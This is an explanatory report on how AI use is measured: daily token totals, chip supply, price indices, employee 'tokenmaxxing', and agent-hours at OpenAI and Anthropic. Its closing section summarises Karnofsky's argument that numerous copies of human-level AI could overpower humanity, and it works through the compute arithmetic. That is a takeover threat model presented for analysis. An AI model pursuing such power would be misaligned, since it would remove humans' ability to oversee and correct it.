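Adding rows together would count some tokens twice. If an app sends a request through OpenRouter to a model that Google runs, both companies can include the same tokens in their totals. Similarly, the same tokens could be assigned to more than one country. When an American company uses a Chinese model through Amazon's cloud, the tokens could count toward the total for China, where the developer is, or for the country where the chips are.

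### ByteDance's 180 trillion a day

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, processes more tokens than any other company in the table. Its 180 trillion tokens a day is nearly four times Google's latest API count and 1.7 times Google's broad total for May. Huxiu (虎嗅网) considers the comparison with the broad total fairer, but only if ByteDance's figure also covers all its products.

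Video makes the total harder to interpret, because generating one second of footage can take tens of thousands of tokens. At 40,000 tokens per second, a ten-second clip uses 400,000 tokens, the equivalent of 300,000 words of text. If ByteDance counts video, 45 million such clips a day would account for a tenth of its total, and 225 million would account for half. The total could then rise by trillions of tokens because people made more short videos or the company raised the resolution, even if the amount of writing and programming stayed the same.

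ByteDance's figure is also hard to reconcile with the national one. It equals 36% of China's 500 trillion, which leaves 320 trillion for the clouds of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu, the telecoms companies, model developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and everyone else. OpenCode's developers said that their coding tool had 100 trillion tokens a day of capacity available for testing just one of Zhipu's models. That was capacity, not use, but it indicates the scale at which a smaller company can operate. 虎嗅网 doubts that these companies together account for only 64% of the country's use. If they account for more, ByteDance may be counting tokens that the national total leaves out.

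A forecaster can still track ByteDance's total over time if the company keeps counting tokens the same way and the share of video stays roughly constant. Without a breakdown, comparing the total with OpenAI's API count is a poor way to judge which company's AI does more.

### Do the totals add up?

According to Epoch AI, the research newsletter Exponential View estimated that providers worldwide processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is about 440 trillion a day, less than China's June total alone.

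Most of this conflict comes from timing. The estimate appears to describe the first quarter of 2026, when China's count was rising from 100 trillion to 140 trillion a day. Interpolating between Google's October and May figures gives about 70 trillion a day. China and Google together then account for about 190 trillion of the 440 trillion, which leaves 250 trillion for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and everyone else, so the figures don't contradict each other.

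By June the world total must have been much higher. If use outside China grew as fast as Google's API count, it rose from about 320 trillion tokens a day in mid-February to 490 trillion in mid-June. Adding China's 500 trillion gives roughly 1 quadrillion a day, more than twice Exponential View's estimate. Growth over those four months can explain nearly all of the apparent contradiction.

China's share is harder to explain. On these numbers, it rose from about 27% of the world's tokens to about 50%, although China has received only about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022. That would mean Chinese companies processed about nine times as many tokens per unit of compute as everyone else in June, up from three or four times as many in the first quarter. Smaller models, less training and chips rented abroad could account for part of the ninefold gap. Differences in definition probably account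 for some of the rest, for instance if China's count includes video and stored text that Exponential View left out, but no one can tell how much from the published figures.

### Epoch AI's case for a shortage

Epoch AI used token totals to examine whether chip supply can keep up with demand. It estimated that Google's and Exponential View's totals were both growing around tenfold a year. If that continued while inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, demand would roughly triple relative to supply each year.

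Epoch AI estimated how many tokens programmers might want to use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6.

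The world has about 30 million software engineers, and about 47% of developers in a 2025 Stack Overflow survey used AI daily. If all those daily users used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Modelling suggests that the world's Blackwell chips could produce even the upper figure if prompts are short, but only an eighth of that if prompts are very long. A shortage would therefore affect long-running coding agents first. Epoch AI predicted that the price of large models would rise and that everyday users would move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly enough to soon match today's best.

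An estimate of tenfold annual growth now looks too high. Google's broad total grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and its API count grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter. The latter matches Li's estimate of growth in the capacity to run agents, so by those two figures capacity has kept pace with use.

Token totals don't measure unmet demand. When chips are short, a company can process only as many tokens as its chips allow, so its total grows only as fast as its capacity, even if customers want more. Pichai said in July that Google was still "supply constrained", so a shortage would explain slower growth in its totals at least as well as weaker demand would.

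The level of use is harder to reconcile with a shortage. Exponential View's estimate is equivalent to about 5 billion tokens a second, probably including input. Even with very long prompts, the modelled chips could process about 64.5 billion input and output tokens a second. If half the chips were used for training and the rest ran at a third of the modelled speed, they could still process about 11 billion a second.

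The size of the models could close much of that gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller. A supply of chips that is ample for Kimi K2.6 could therefore be too small for the best models. But the supply model covers only Blackwell chips, and the world's other AI chips would add capacity. Epoch AI's argument is most convincing for large models that run long tasks, and much weaker for AI as a whole.

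### Prices and limits since the spring

Providers were already rationing use of their models when Epoch AI made its forecast. Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. In July 2026, Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to TechNode. From 9 October, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models previously available to them, Rijo reports. This fits Epoch AI's prediction of a move to smaller models, but Google gave no reason for the change and could also have made it to sell more subscriptions.

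Prices have risen in China after two years of cuts. CAICT's normalised average price for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 金融界. Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan. Scarcity may not fully explain the increase, because Chinese models also improved and their average output speed rose from 38 tokens a second in 2025 to 78 in August 2026.

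Costs have fallen, however, for some of the most heavily used products. Pichai said that in the second quarter Google cut the cost of a response in AI Mode, its conversational search, to the lowest level since launch, even as it added more advanced features. AI can therefore become cheaper to provide to a billion people using search while chips for the largest models are in short supply.

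## Why a token is not a fixed unit of work

Google's broad token total rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, but the amount of work its models did may have grown by much more or much less. The same text can become more or fewer tokens depending on the model, and tokens vary in how much computing they take and how much they contribute to a finished task. All three factors can change from one year to the next, and a published total does not separate them.

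### From text to tokens

Every language model has a tokeniser, a program that cuts text into chunks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from a large sample of text and give the most common strings their own chunks. A language that is rare in the sample gets few chunks, so the tokeniser breaks its words into small fragments.

Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, ran the same 1,012 sentences in 18 languages through 16 tokenisers. Tamil took 7.65 times as many tokens as English with Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser, but only 1.47 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser. Malay took between 1.22 and 1.62 times as many as English. A Tamil newspaper that switched from Llama 3 to Gemma 3 could therefore cut its token count by roughly four-fifths while processing the same articles.

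The choice of tokeniser matters much less for English, where the highest count was 1.22 times the lowest. The ratio was at most 1.21 for each of the 24 programming languages tested. The problem can therefore mostly be ignored when tracking coding agents, but not when comparing countries. A company's token total can also jump or drop when it releases a model with a new tokeniser. Aun and colleagues used news text for the human languages and could not test two leading developers' tokenisers, which are not public, so the differences could be somewhat larger in practice.

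### From tokens to computing

The amount of arithmetic per token varies between models because it grows with the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process that token. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as the conversion of energy into tokens, gives a range from about 2 billion to 800 billion operations per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) cites a DeepSeek model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, an 18-fold reduction.

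Even with one model on one chip, the cost of a token depends on how many requests the chip serves each time it loads the parameters. Aun and colleagues calculated that, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a workstation chip, an output token costs 22.5 times as much when the chip serves one request as when it serves 70 at once, the most that fit in its memory. Across 648 combinations of settings, the ratio ranged from 10 to 48.

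Cached input is also hard to weigh. Some providers charge only 5% to 10% of the normal input rate for it. But when Aun and colleagues measured the cost for requests with 420-token answers, a cached token cost about 58% as much as a new one, because the chip has to keep fetching it while it writes the answer. Leaving cached input out of a total therefore understates the computing, and counting it in full overstates the computing.

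Aun and colleagues also proved that no meter for individual requests can completely solve the batching problem. An ideal meter would be additive, meaning that the reading for a group of requests is the sum of their separate readings. It would be independent of other traffic, so that a request gets the same reading on a busy chip as on a quiet one. It would also be exactly cost-reflective, meaning that the total reading is always proportional to the resources used, at a rate fixed in advance. No meter can have all three properties when requests share a chip in batches of varying size.

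A small example shows that a token is not a fixed unit of work. Suppose that a model's parameters take up 8 gigabytes, that each request needs another 0.25 gigabytes of stored results at every step, and that we measure work by the amount of data the chip moves. Ten identical requests each need a 100-token answer.

served together: 100 × (8 + 10 × 0.25) = 1,050 gigabytes

served one at a time: 10 × 100 × (8 + 0.25) = 8,250 gigabytes

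If the meter is independent of other traffic, each request gets the same reading in both cases, say 100 units. If it is also additive, the ten requests total 1,000 units in both cases. But an exactly cost-reflective meter would give different totals, because the second cost is nearly eight times the first. The same contradiction arises with any two batch sizes, as long as requests in a batch share the cost of loading the parameters.

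Every way of charging for AI therefore involves a trade-off. Under a fixed price list, charges don't match actual costs, so the operator loses money when its servers are quiet. If the operator instead divides the actual cost among customers afterwards, each customer's bill depends on what other customers were doing. Renting out a chip by the hour avoids both problems but doesn't measure individual requests. It is hard to calculate national or global totals without additivity and independence, so those totals can only approximate the computing behind them.

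### From tokens to finished tasks

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) studied the cost of hidden reasoning using 151 runs on seven benchmarks. Hidden reasoning made up 94.7% of the total cost in the median run of a reasoning model. Most benchmark questions are short, but coding agents read far more than they write, so the share would probably be lower for them.

The extra tokens sometimes achieve very little. When Wani and colleagues compared the medium and highest effort settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the benefit depended on the type of task. Their figures imply the following:

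| Benchmark | What it tests | Increase in tokens | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | about 2.3-fold | +2.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Mostly knowledge | about 5.9-fold | +1.5 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | about 3.3-fold | −0.5 points |

Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the last, and least where the model either knew a fact or didn't.

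Agents can multiply this overhead. An agent that keeps all its earlier output in its prompt rereads that output at each later step. If an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt and writes 1,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, it reads 290,000 tokens in total. If it writes 3,000 at each step, it reads 670,000, although it may be doing the same job. Wani and colleagues note that the overhead does not multiply in this way when the software discards the hidden working after each step.

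Better models, by contrast, can often do the same task with fewer tokens. Epoch AI found that models needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach a certain score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but only 5 million in December. The cost fell by less than the token count, only about threefold, so each token had become almost three times as expensive.

Smaller networks, cheaper chips and price competition also lower the cost of a task. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question.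 Tabarrok (2026) repeats this example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

Other estimates are lower or much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold of that to better algorithms. An earlier study by Epoch AI found annual declines of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and score. A weakness of all these estimates is that a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may still do worse on real work, especially if its developer trained it for similar tests.

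Suppose a company uses AI to review contracts, and the reviews are equally good every year. In the second year it switches to a reasoning model of the same size. In the third year it switches to a better model that is half the size and reasons more briefly.

| Year | Contracts a day | Tokens per contract | Tokens a day | Operations per token | Operations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million | 200 billion | 4 × 10^17 |
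| 2 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million | 200 billion | 4 × 10^18 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 10 million | 100 billion | 1 × 10^18 |

In the second year, tokens rise tenfold while the work done only doubles. In the third, tokens fall by half while the work doubles again, so a forecaster who saw only the token counts would think the company was cutting back on AI.

The result also depends on the assumption that the reviews were equally good in both years. If lawyers had to redo half of the reviews in the first year but only a quarter in the second, the number of usable reviews would rise from 500 to 1,500 a day. The work done would have tripled, and some of the extra tokens would have gone toward improving the reviews.

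### Ways to correct the count

*Position* proposes counting tokens only at a stated level of quality and speed. For a data centre that meets both targets, the paper gives this formula:

tokens per second = min(computing power / operations per token, electrical power / energy per token) × utilisation

The limit is set by chips or electricity, whichever is scarcer. To use the formula, an operator needs its models' benchmark scores, response times and energy use per token, as well as the power that reaches its chips and how busy they are. The formula works well for comparing two data centres that run similar models, but it is less useful for measuring work over several years, since the best models of one year may be obsolete by the next. It also counts the token as the finished product, so a model that needs 10,000 tokens for a good contract review appears five times as productive as one that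 needs 2,000 for an equally good review.

Aun and colleagues weight tokens by the computing they require. Their unit is the work of generating one token with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a specified setup, in a batch of 32 requests. A longer prompt or a larger model adds units according to a published formula. They tested the method in a simulation with four models and five types of customer, calibrated with measurements from three real chips. When customers were billed by plain token count, the one who paid most for a given amount of chip time paid 7.36 times as much as the one who paid least. The new unit reduced that ratio to 2.39, and correcting for actual batch sizes reduced it to 1.06.

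That is a large improvement, although the measurements come from a single computer with one generation of chip. The method requires a record of each request's length and reused text, technical details of each model and, for the best accuracy, the batch size. Most of this is information that only the operators have. Even with perfect data, the method would estimate inference compute, not work. In the contract example, compute falls by three-quarters in the third year while the number of reviews doubles.

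Economists often measure output by valuing it at the prices of a fixed year. They could do the same for AI, but it would solve the problem only if they priced the finished task instead of the token. Suppose the contract company paid $10 per million tokens in the first year and $4 in the second. Its spending would have risen from $20 to $80 a day. At the first year's price per token, the second year's tokens would have cost $200 a day, a tenfold rise that only reflects the growth in tokens. At the first year's price per contract, 2 cents, the second year's reviews would have cost $40 a day, which matches the twofold rise in contracts reviewed.

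Weighting tokens by constant prices can still correct for differences between models, because tokens from expensive models count for more. At the average prices that CAICT reported for 2026, one token from a foreign model would count as much as almost nine from a Chinese model. China's share of the world's tokens in June would then fall from about half to about a tenth, which is close to its share of AI compute. This is a rough calculation because CAICT averaged prices across models without weighting them by usage. A proper calculation would need each model's token count, the prices customers paid after discounts, and a way to value free chatbots and companies' internal use.

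### A price index like the one for computers

Statisticians faced a similar problem with computers, which kept getting faster while their prices changed little. They estimated how much buyers paid for speed, memory and storage, then calculated how the price of a machine with fixed specifications had changed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, does this for AI models, using a capability score in place of the specifications:

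log(price per token) = constant + b × capability + month effect + error

Here b measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects measure how price changes at constant capability. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that followed each existing model's price fell by only 7% a year, because most of the quality-adjusted decline came from new models that cost about as much as the weaker ones before them.

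Dividing spending by such a price index gives a quality-adjusted estimate of how much AI people bought, but the result depends heavily on the index. If spending triples in a year, the estimated quantity rises fivefold if prices fall by 40%, and 39-fold if they fall 13-fold, which is Roodman's figure.

The two estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, which includes savings from using fewer tokens, while Zhu tracks the price per token across the whole market. Zhu also tried to calculate the price per completed task but could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts for that calculation were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Roodman's data.

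A market-wide index is safer for total spending, because many customers don't buy the cheapest model that can do the job. A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that many companies used Anthropic's Opus models for everything, including emails. But Zhu's index leaves out changes in tokens per task, so it would still count wasteful reasoning as output.

The capability scale is another weak point. Zhu found signs that developers may have trained models on six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six left the models' ranking almost unchanged but reduced the estimated fall in price from 40% to 29% a year, and the new interval included no fall. The index depends on how far apart the models are, not just on their order, so the ECI's lack of a natural unit affects it too.

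A better index would need monthly measurements of how many tokens each model uses on a fixed set of tasks, along with what customers spend on each model. Independent testers could start collecting the token counts now at fairly low cost, but operators would have to supply the spending data.

### When companies reward token use

A measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to inflate it. In early 2026, some technology executives treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, a trend known as "tokenmaxxing". Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use, according to *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

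Staff can easily raise their token totals by leaving agents running, choosing the highest effort setting or asking for reports that nobody will read. The Associated Press reported that costs were rising without a similar increase in productivity. It did not measure how much of the use was wasted, and some of the extra tokens may have gone to experiments that proved useful later.

By June, Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard of employees' AI use, and AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting how much staff could use, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing*. The companies using AI most heavily were spending $7,500 per employee a month. Such limits could reduce token totals even if employees get as much useful work from AI, so a forecaster should not take a drop as a loss of interest.

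Such incentives may also have distorted Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens programmers want. The low end of its range came from Meta's employees, so if the competition was running at the time, even that figure may be too high.

Companies that sell AI by the token also have an incentive to inflate the count. Customers usually can't see the reasoning tokens they pay for, and Aun and colleagues note that customers find it hard to detect when a provider overstates the number. An outside audit could catch tokens that a provider reported but never generated, but not needless tokens that the model did produce. Weighting tokens by compute would not remove the needless ones either, because they use as much chip time as useful ones.

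## Agent-hours: counting how long AI agents work

OpenAI and Anthropic now report how long their agents run and compare the total with the hours their staff work. The comparison is easy to misread, because an hour of an agent's running time can replace several days of human work or none. The hour's apparent advantage over the token as a unit is that it does not depend on a tokeniser or on how much hidden reasoning a model generates.

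### Running time, human time and concurrency

An agent's running time is how long it spends on a task, measured in agent-hours. A task's human time is how long a skilled person would need to do it without AI. METR's time horizon is also measured in human time. Concurrency is the number of agents running at the same time.

Suppose a company wants to move its invoices to a new database, a job that would take one of its programmers four hours. An agent might finish it in 20 minutes. It might also misinterpret the old database, run for 12 hours overnight and produce nothing usable. Or the programmer might give the job to four agents at once and keep the best result.

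| What happens | Running time | Human time of the finished work | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent finishes in 20 minutes | 0.33 agent-hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| One agent runs for 12 hours and fails | 12 agent-hours | None | 1 |
| Four agents each finish in 20 minutes | 1.33 agent-hours | 4 hours | 4 |

If the company had one such quick success and one such failed night on the same day, it would record 12.3 agent-hours, 97% of them from the failed run.

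Real runs vary about as much. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers whose agents ran for from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. *AgentTime* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents had to rebuild existing programs, work that can take people hours or days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average and passed 65.1% of the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran for 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. Claude therefore used almost five times as many agent-hours to pass slightly more of the tests.

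Simple arithmetic connects running time with concurrency:

average number of agents running = agent-hours in a period / hours in the period

No such formula converts either of them to human time. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know which tasks the agents completed and how long people take to do them.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight agent-hours, so this is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time, so the ratio at least tripled in about eleven weeks.

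In an imaginary research organisation of 1,000 people, the same ratio would give:

1,000 × 3.1 × 8 = 24,800 agent-hours a day

24,800 / 24 = about 1,030 agents running continuously

An agent running 24 hours a day works three eight-hour agent-workdays, so 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher per day is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running continuously. If all the agents ran only during an eight-hour working day, 3,100 would be running at once. The real pattern is probably in between, with more agents running during the day than overnight.

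In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the ratio as more than "three days of research output" for each day that researchers work. But OpenAI compared hours worked, not output. The failed night in the database example would add one and a half agent-workdays to such a total.

OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its metrics cover most but not all use of coding agents, so the true running time could be higher. OpenAI does not explain how it treats pauses in a run, or whether a person's ten-hour day counts as one workday or 1.25. It is also unclear whether the total includes subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to handle parts of its task. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* repeats a claim that it does, but OpenAI mentions subagents only when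 discussing its concurrency figures.

Use is very uneven. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. That $7,000 is nearly as much as the companies using AI most heavily were spending per employee in a month, according to Constantin's report on "tokenminimizing". In the organisation of 1,000, the top 100 people would use at least $700,000 a day and the bottom 500 about $300,000 at most. So the typical researcher probably has far fewer than 24.8 agent-hours a day, and a minority has far more.

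If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940. Dividing by 24.8 gives at least $38 per agent-hour, provided the spending and the running time cover the same use. OpenAI's cost for that hour may be quite different, since API prices include whatever margin it earns from customers.

### How often people had to step in

OpenAI also measured how often its agents succeeded, grouping tasks by the estimated time a human would need and using an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months.

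The four to eight hours are how long the tasks take a human. Kahn writes of "tasks that took agents between four and eight hours", but that would be the agents' running time, which is a different finding. The agents may have finished many of these tasks in well under an hour.

OpenAI reports only whether an intervention took place, not whether it was a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging. It also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so a random sample of research tasks might have needed more help. Still, the result makes it implausible that the 3.1 agent-workdays were mostly unattended work on long tasks. If a researcher spends an hour steering an agent through a six-hour task, the agent saves only five hours.

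### Running time among Codex users

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues explain their measurements much more fully in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). They studied how OpenAI's staff, business account holders and personal account holders used Codex, OpenAI's agent tool for programming and office work. They timed each turn, which is everything the agent does in response to one message from the user. They included pauses of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses and removed longer ones, which often mean the agent is waiting for its user. They added up the durations of all the turns each person started in a day, so two agents running side by side for an hour count as two agent-hours. They excluded turns that a script launched in bulk.

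On 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 agent-hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently been running about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and this had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a rounder figure of more than 60 hours.

The 2.5 hours is a median for active employees across the company in June, while the 24.8 agent-hours per researcher is an average for the research organisation in August, which helps explain the gap between them. A few very heavy users raise an average much more than a median. Research was also the department where use grew fastest. The median researcher produced 56 times as many output tokens in June as in November 2025.

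In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI with business or personal accounts never had two turns running in parallel. At OpenAI, that share was only 10.7%, and 28.6% of users had five or more agents running at once at some point. These are weekly peaks, so a person who ran five agents for one minute counts the same as a person who ran five all week.

To estimate human time, Johnston and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, how many minutes of hands-on work each request would take an experienced person without AI, not counting approvals, waiting or the time a computer takes to build a program. The requests came from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

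| Share of users with at least one request that would take a person | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| At least 8 hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The growth is striking, but these are shares of users, not of tasks. A user counts if they made even one ambitious request in a month. The model also estimated the size of the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex completed them.

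Johnston and colleagues checked the estimates against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers, so they account for about 42% of the variation in those times. The model can roughly tell long problems from short ones. The check provides little evidence about tasks of eight hours or more, because the fastest competitors solve contest problems in far less time. OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

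The study's longest running times come from OpenAI's staff, while its figures for human time come from a small sample of personal users. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how much human work an agent-hour at OpenAI replaces.

### Anthropic's agent-hours

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. That is almost twice OpenAI's ratio for the same month, though OpenAI's ratio is for coding agents and its research organisation.

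The speed of the agents could matter even more. In the *AgentTime* test, Claude took almost five times as long as OpenAI's agent on similar work. If the same were true inside the two companies, six hours of work by Anthropic's agents would accomplish about as much as 1.2 hours by OpenAI's. That difference alone would reverse the ranking and put OpenAI well ahead. However, the test used older models and only one kind of task, so its result can't be used to convert one company's agent-hours into the other's.

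### How much work runs with light supervision

An agent that needs correcting every ten minutes can log as many agent-hours as one that works alone all afternoon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes another measure that captures this difference: the share of AI research and development that AI performs, at several levels of independence.

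According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of Anthropic's internal AI R&D that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it needs no human. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. In August, Claude led 26% of the work and was at least a collaborator in over 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

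Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution.

The direction of this change is more believable than the exact percentages. Claude judged its own role, and if it consistently rated that role too generously, the share would be too high. The task list came from July, so if Anthropic applied it to earlier months, it would have missed work that staff had stopped doing by July. The share also depends on how tasks are weighted, because if AI leads mostly small tasks, it could lead 26% of the tasks on a list while people still spend nearly all their time on the others.

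The measure is also a share, so it can miss growth in the amount of AI-led work. If Anthropic doubled its research and AI still led 26% of it, the amount of AI-led work would double but the share would not change. Agent-hours would probably rise. They are therefore most informative alongside a measure of supervision such as this share, since a rise in both would mean that agents were running more and needing less guidance. Neither measures the pace of research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that this pace had roughly doubled on well-defined tasks at Anthropic, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

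### More hours without more work

Faster hardware reduces the agent-hours needed for a given amount of work. Suppose agents do 1,000 database jobs a day at 20 minutes each, or 333 agent-hours. If new chips double the agents' speed, the same jobs take 167 agent-hours. If the company then gives the agents twice as many jobs, the total returns to 333, and a forecaster who saw only agent-hours would miss the doubling of the work.

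Operators can also change total agent-hours by changing how many users share a chip. In Epoch AI's model of a rack of Blackwell chips, raising the number of simultaneous users from 100 to 870 makes each answer take about 40% longer. Agents on the fuller rack would work up to 40% more hours on the same tasks.

Waiting also inflates the count. An agent might monitor a training run for ten hours, checking it for one minute every 20 minutes. Under Johnston and colleagues' rule, every pause is short enough to count, so the agent logs about ten hours. If it checked every 40 minutes, the pauses would not count and it would log only about 15 minutes. The example is realistic, since monitoring runs was one of the uses that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August.

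Subagents can increase the total agent-hours while making a job faster. An agent that needs 100 minutes to write a report might instead divide the work among five subagents. Each might take 25 minutes rather than 20, because they all have to read the same background material, and the main agent waits for them to finish. The user gets the report in a quarter of the time, but six agents have run for 25 minutes each, so the total rises from 1.7 agent-hours to 2.5.

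These problems are smaller within one company over a few months, as long as it keeps the same tool and counting rules. OpenAI's rise from below one agent-workday to 3.1 is therefore better evidence than the comparison with Anthropic, though OpenAI also adopted new models over the summer and could have changed how it used subagents. Publishing the number of tokens processed in those hours would help outsiders tell whether agents were doing more or waiting longer.

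### No total for the economy

No published estimate covers the agent-hours of a whole country, let alone the world. OpenAI and Anthropic publish ratios of agent-hours to their own staff's hours, and Chan and colleagues describe AI companies' reporting of such indicators as incomplete and uneven.

OpenAI's ratio can't be applied elsewhere, because its staff know the tools unusually well and have no usage limits. Applying its 24.8 agent-hours a day to each of the world's 30 million software engineers would give an absurd result of about 31 million agents running at all times. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks before mid-June, only 17.3% of those with business accounts and under 1% of those with personal accounts used Codex at all.

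Even a complete count of agent-hours would cover a much larger share of AI use for some groups than for others. In June, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for business accounts and 16.5% for personal accounts. Agent-hours would therefore cover nearly all of this use by OpenAI's staff but only about a sixth of it on personal accounts.

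The line between agents and chatbots is also blurred. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, such as a web search, while about 40% of Codex turns used none. If OpenAI started counting every ChatGPT turn that used a tool as agent work, its agent-hours could suddenly jump. To publish comparable totals, providers would first have to agree on what an agent is, and then on how to treat pauses and subagents.

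## Converting computation into human-equivalent workers

Agent-hours leave out how much human work the agents replace. Analysts who count human-equivalent workers try to fill that gap by estimating how many people, working full time, would do the same work. Nearly all of them use a version of one formula:

workers = computing power available / computing power needed for one worker's output

To express AI computation as a number of human-equivalent workers, analysts divide the total, taken from chip counts or token totals, by the amount equivalent to one worker. That amount is harder to estimate than the total because no AI system does everything a person does in a day's work. Analysts have based it on the human brain's computing power, the speed of human thought, and how much text AI models produce when they do particular tasks. For the same hardware, the resulting estimates differ by a factor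 of more than 200.

### From copies to workers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky used the formula to argue that AI would not need superhuman intelligence to overpower humanity, because human-level AI could become numerous enough. Karnofsky imagined a company that develops the first AI able to do anything a person can do remotely, around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. If the company then spends as much computing on running the AI as it spent on training it, it gets:

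10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

That much computing could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal in number to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The number is large because training a system takes far more computing than running a copy of it. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. Hardware that finished training in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion at once. Both inputs were guesses about a system that did not exist, and the 10^14 figure was only a tenth of the central estimate in the research Karnofsky drew on.

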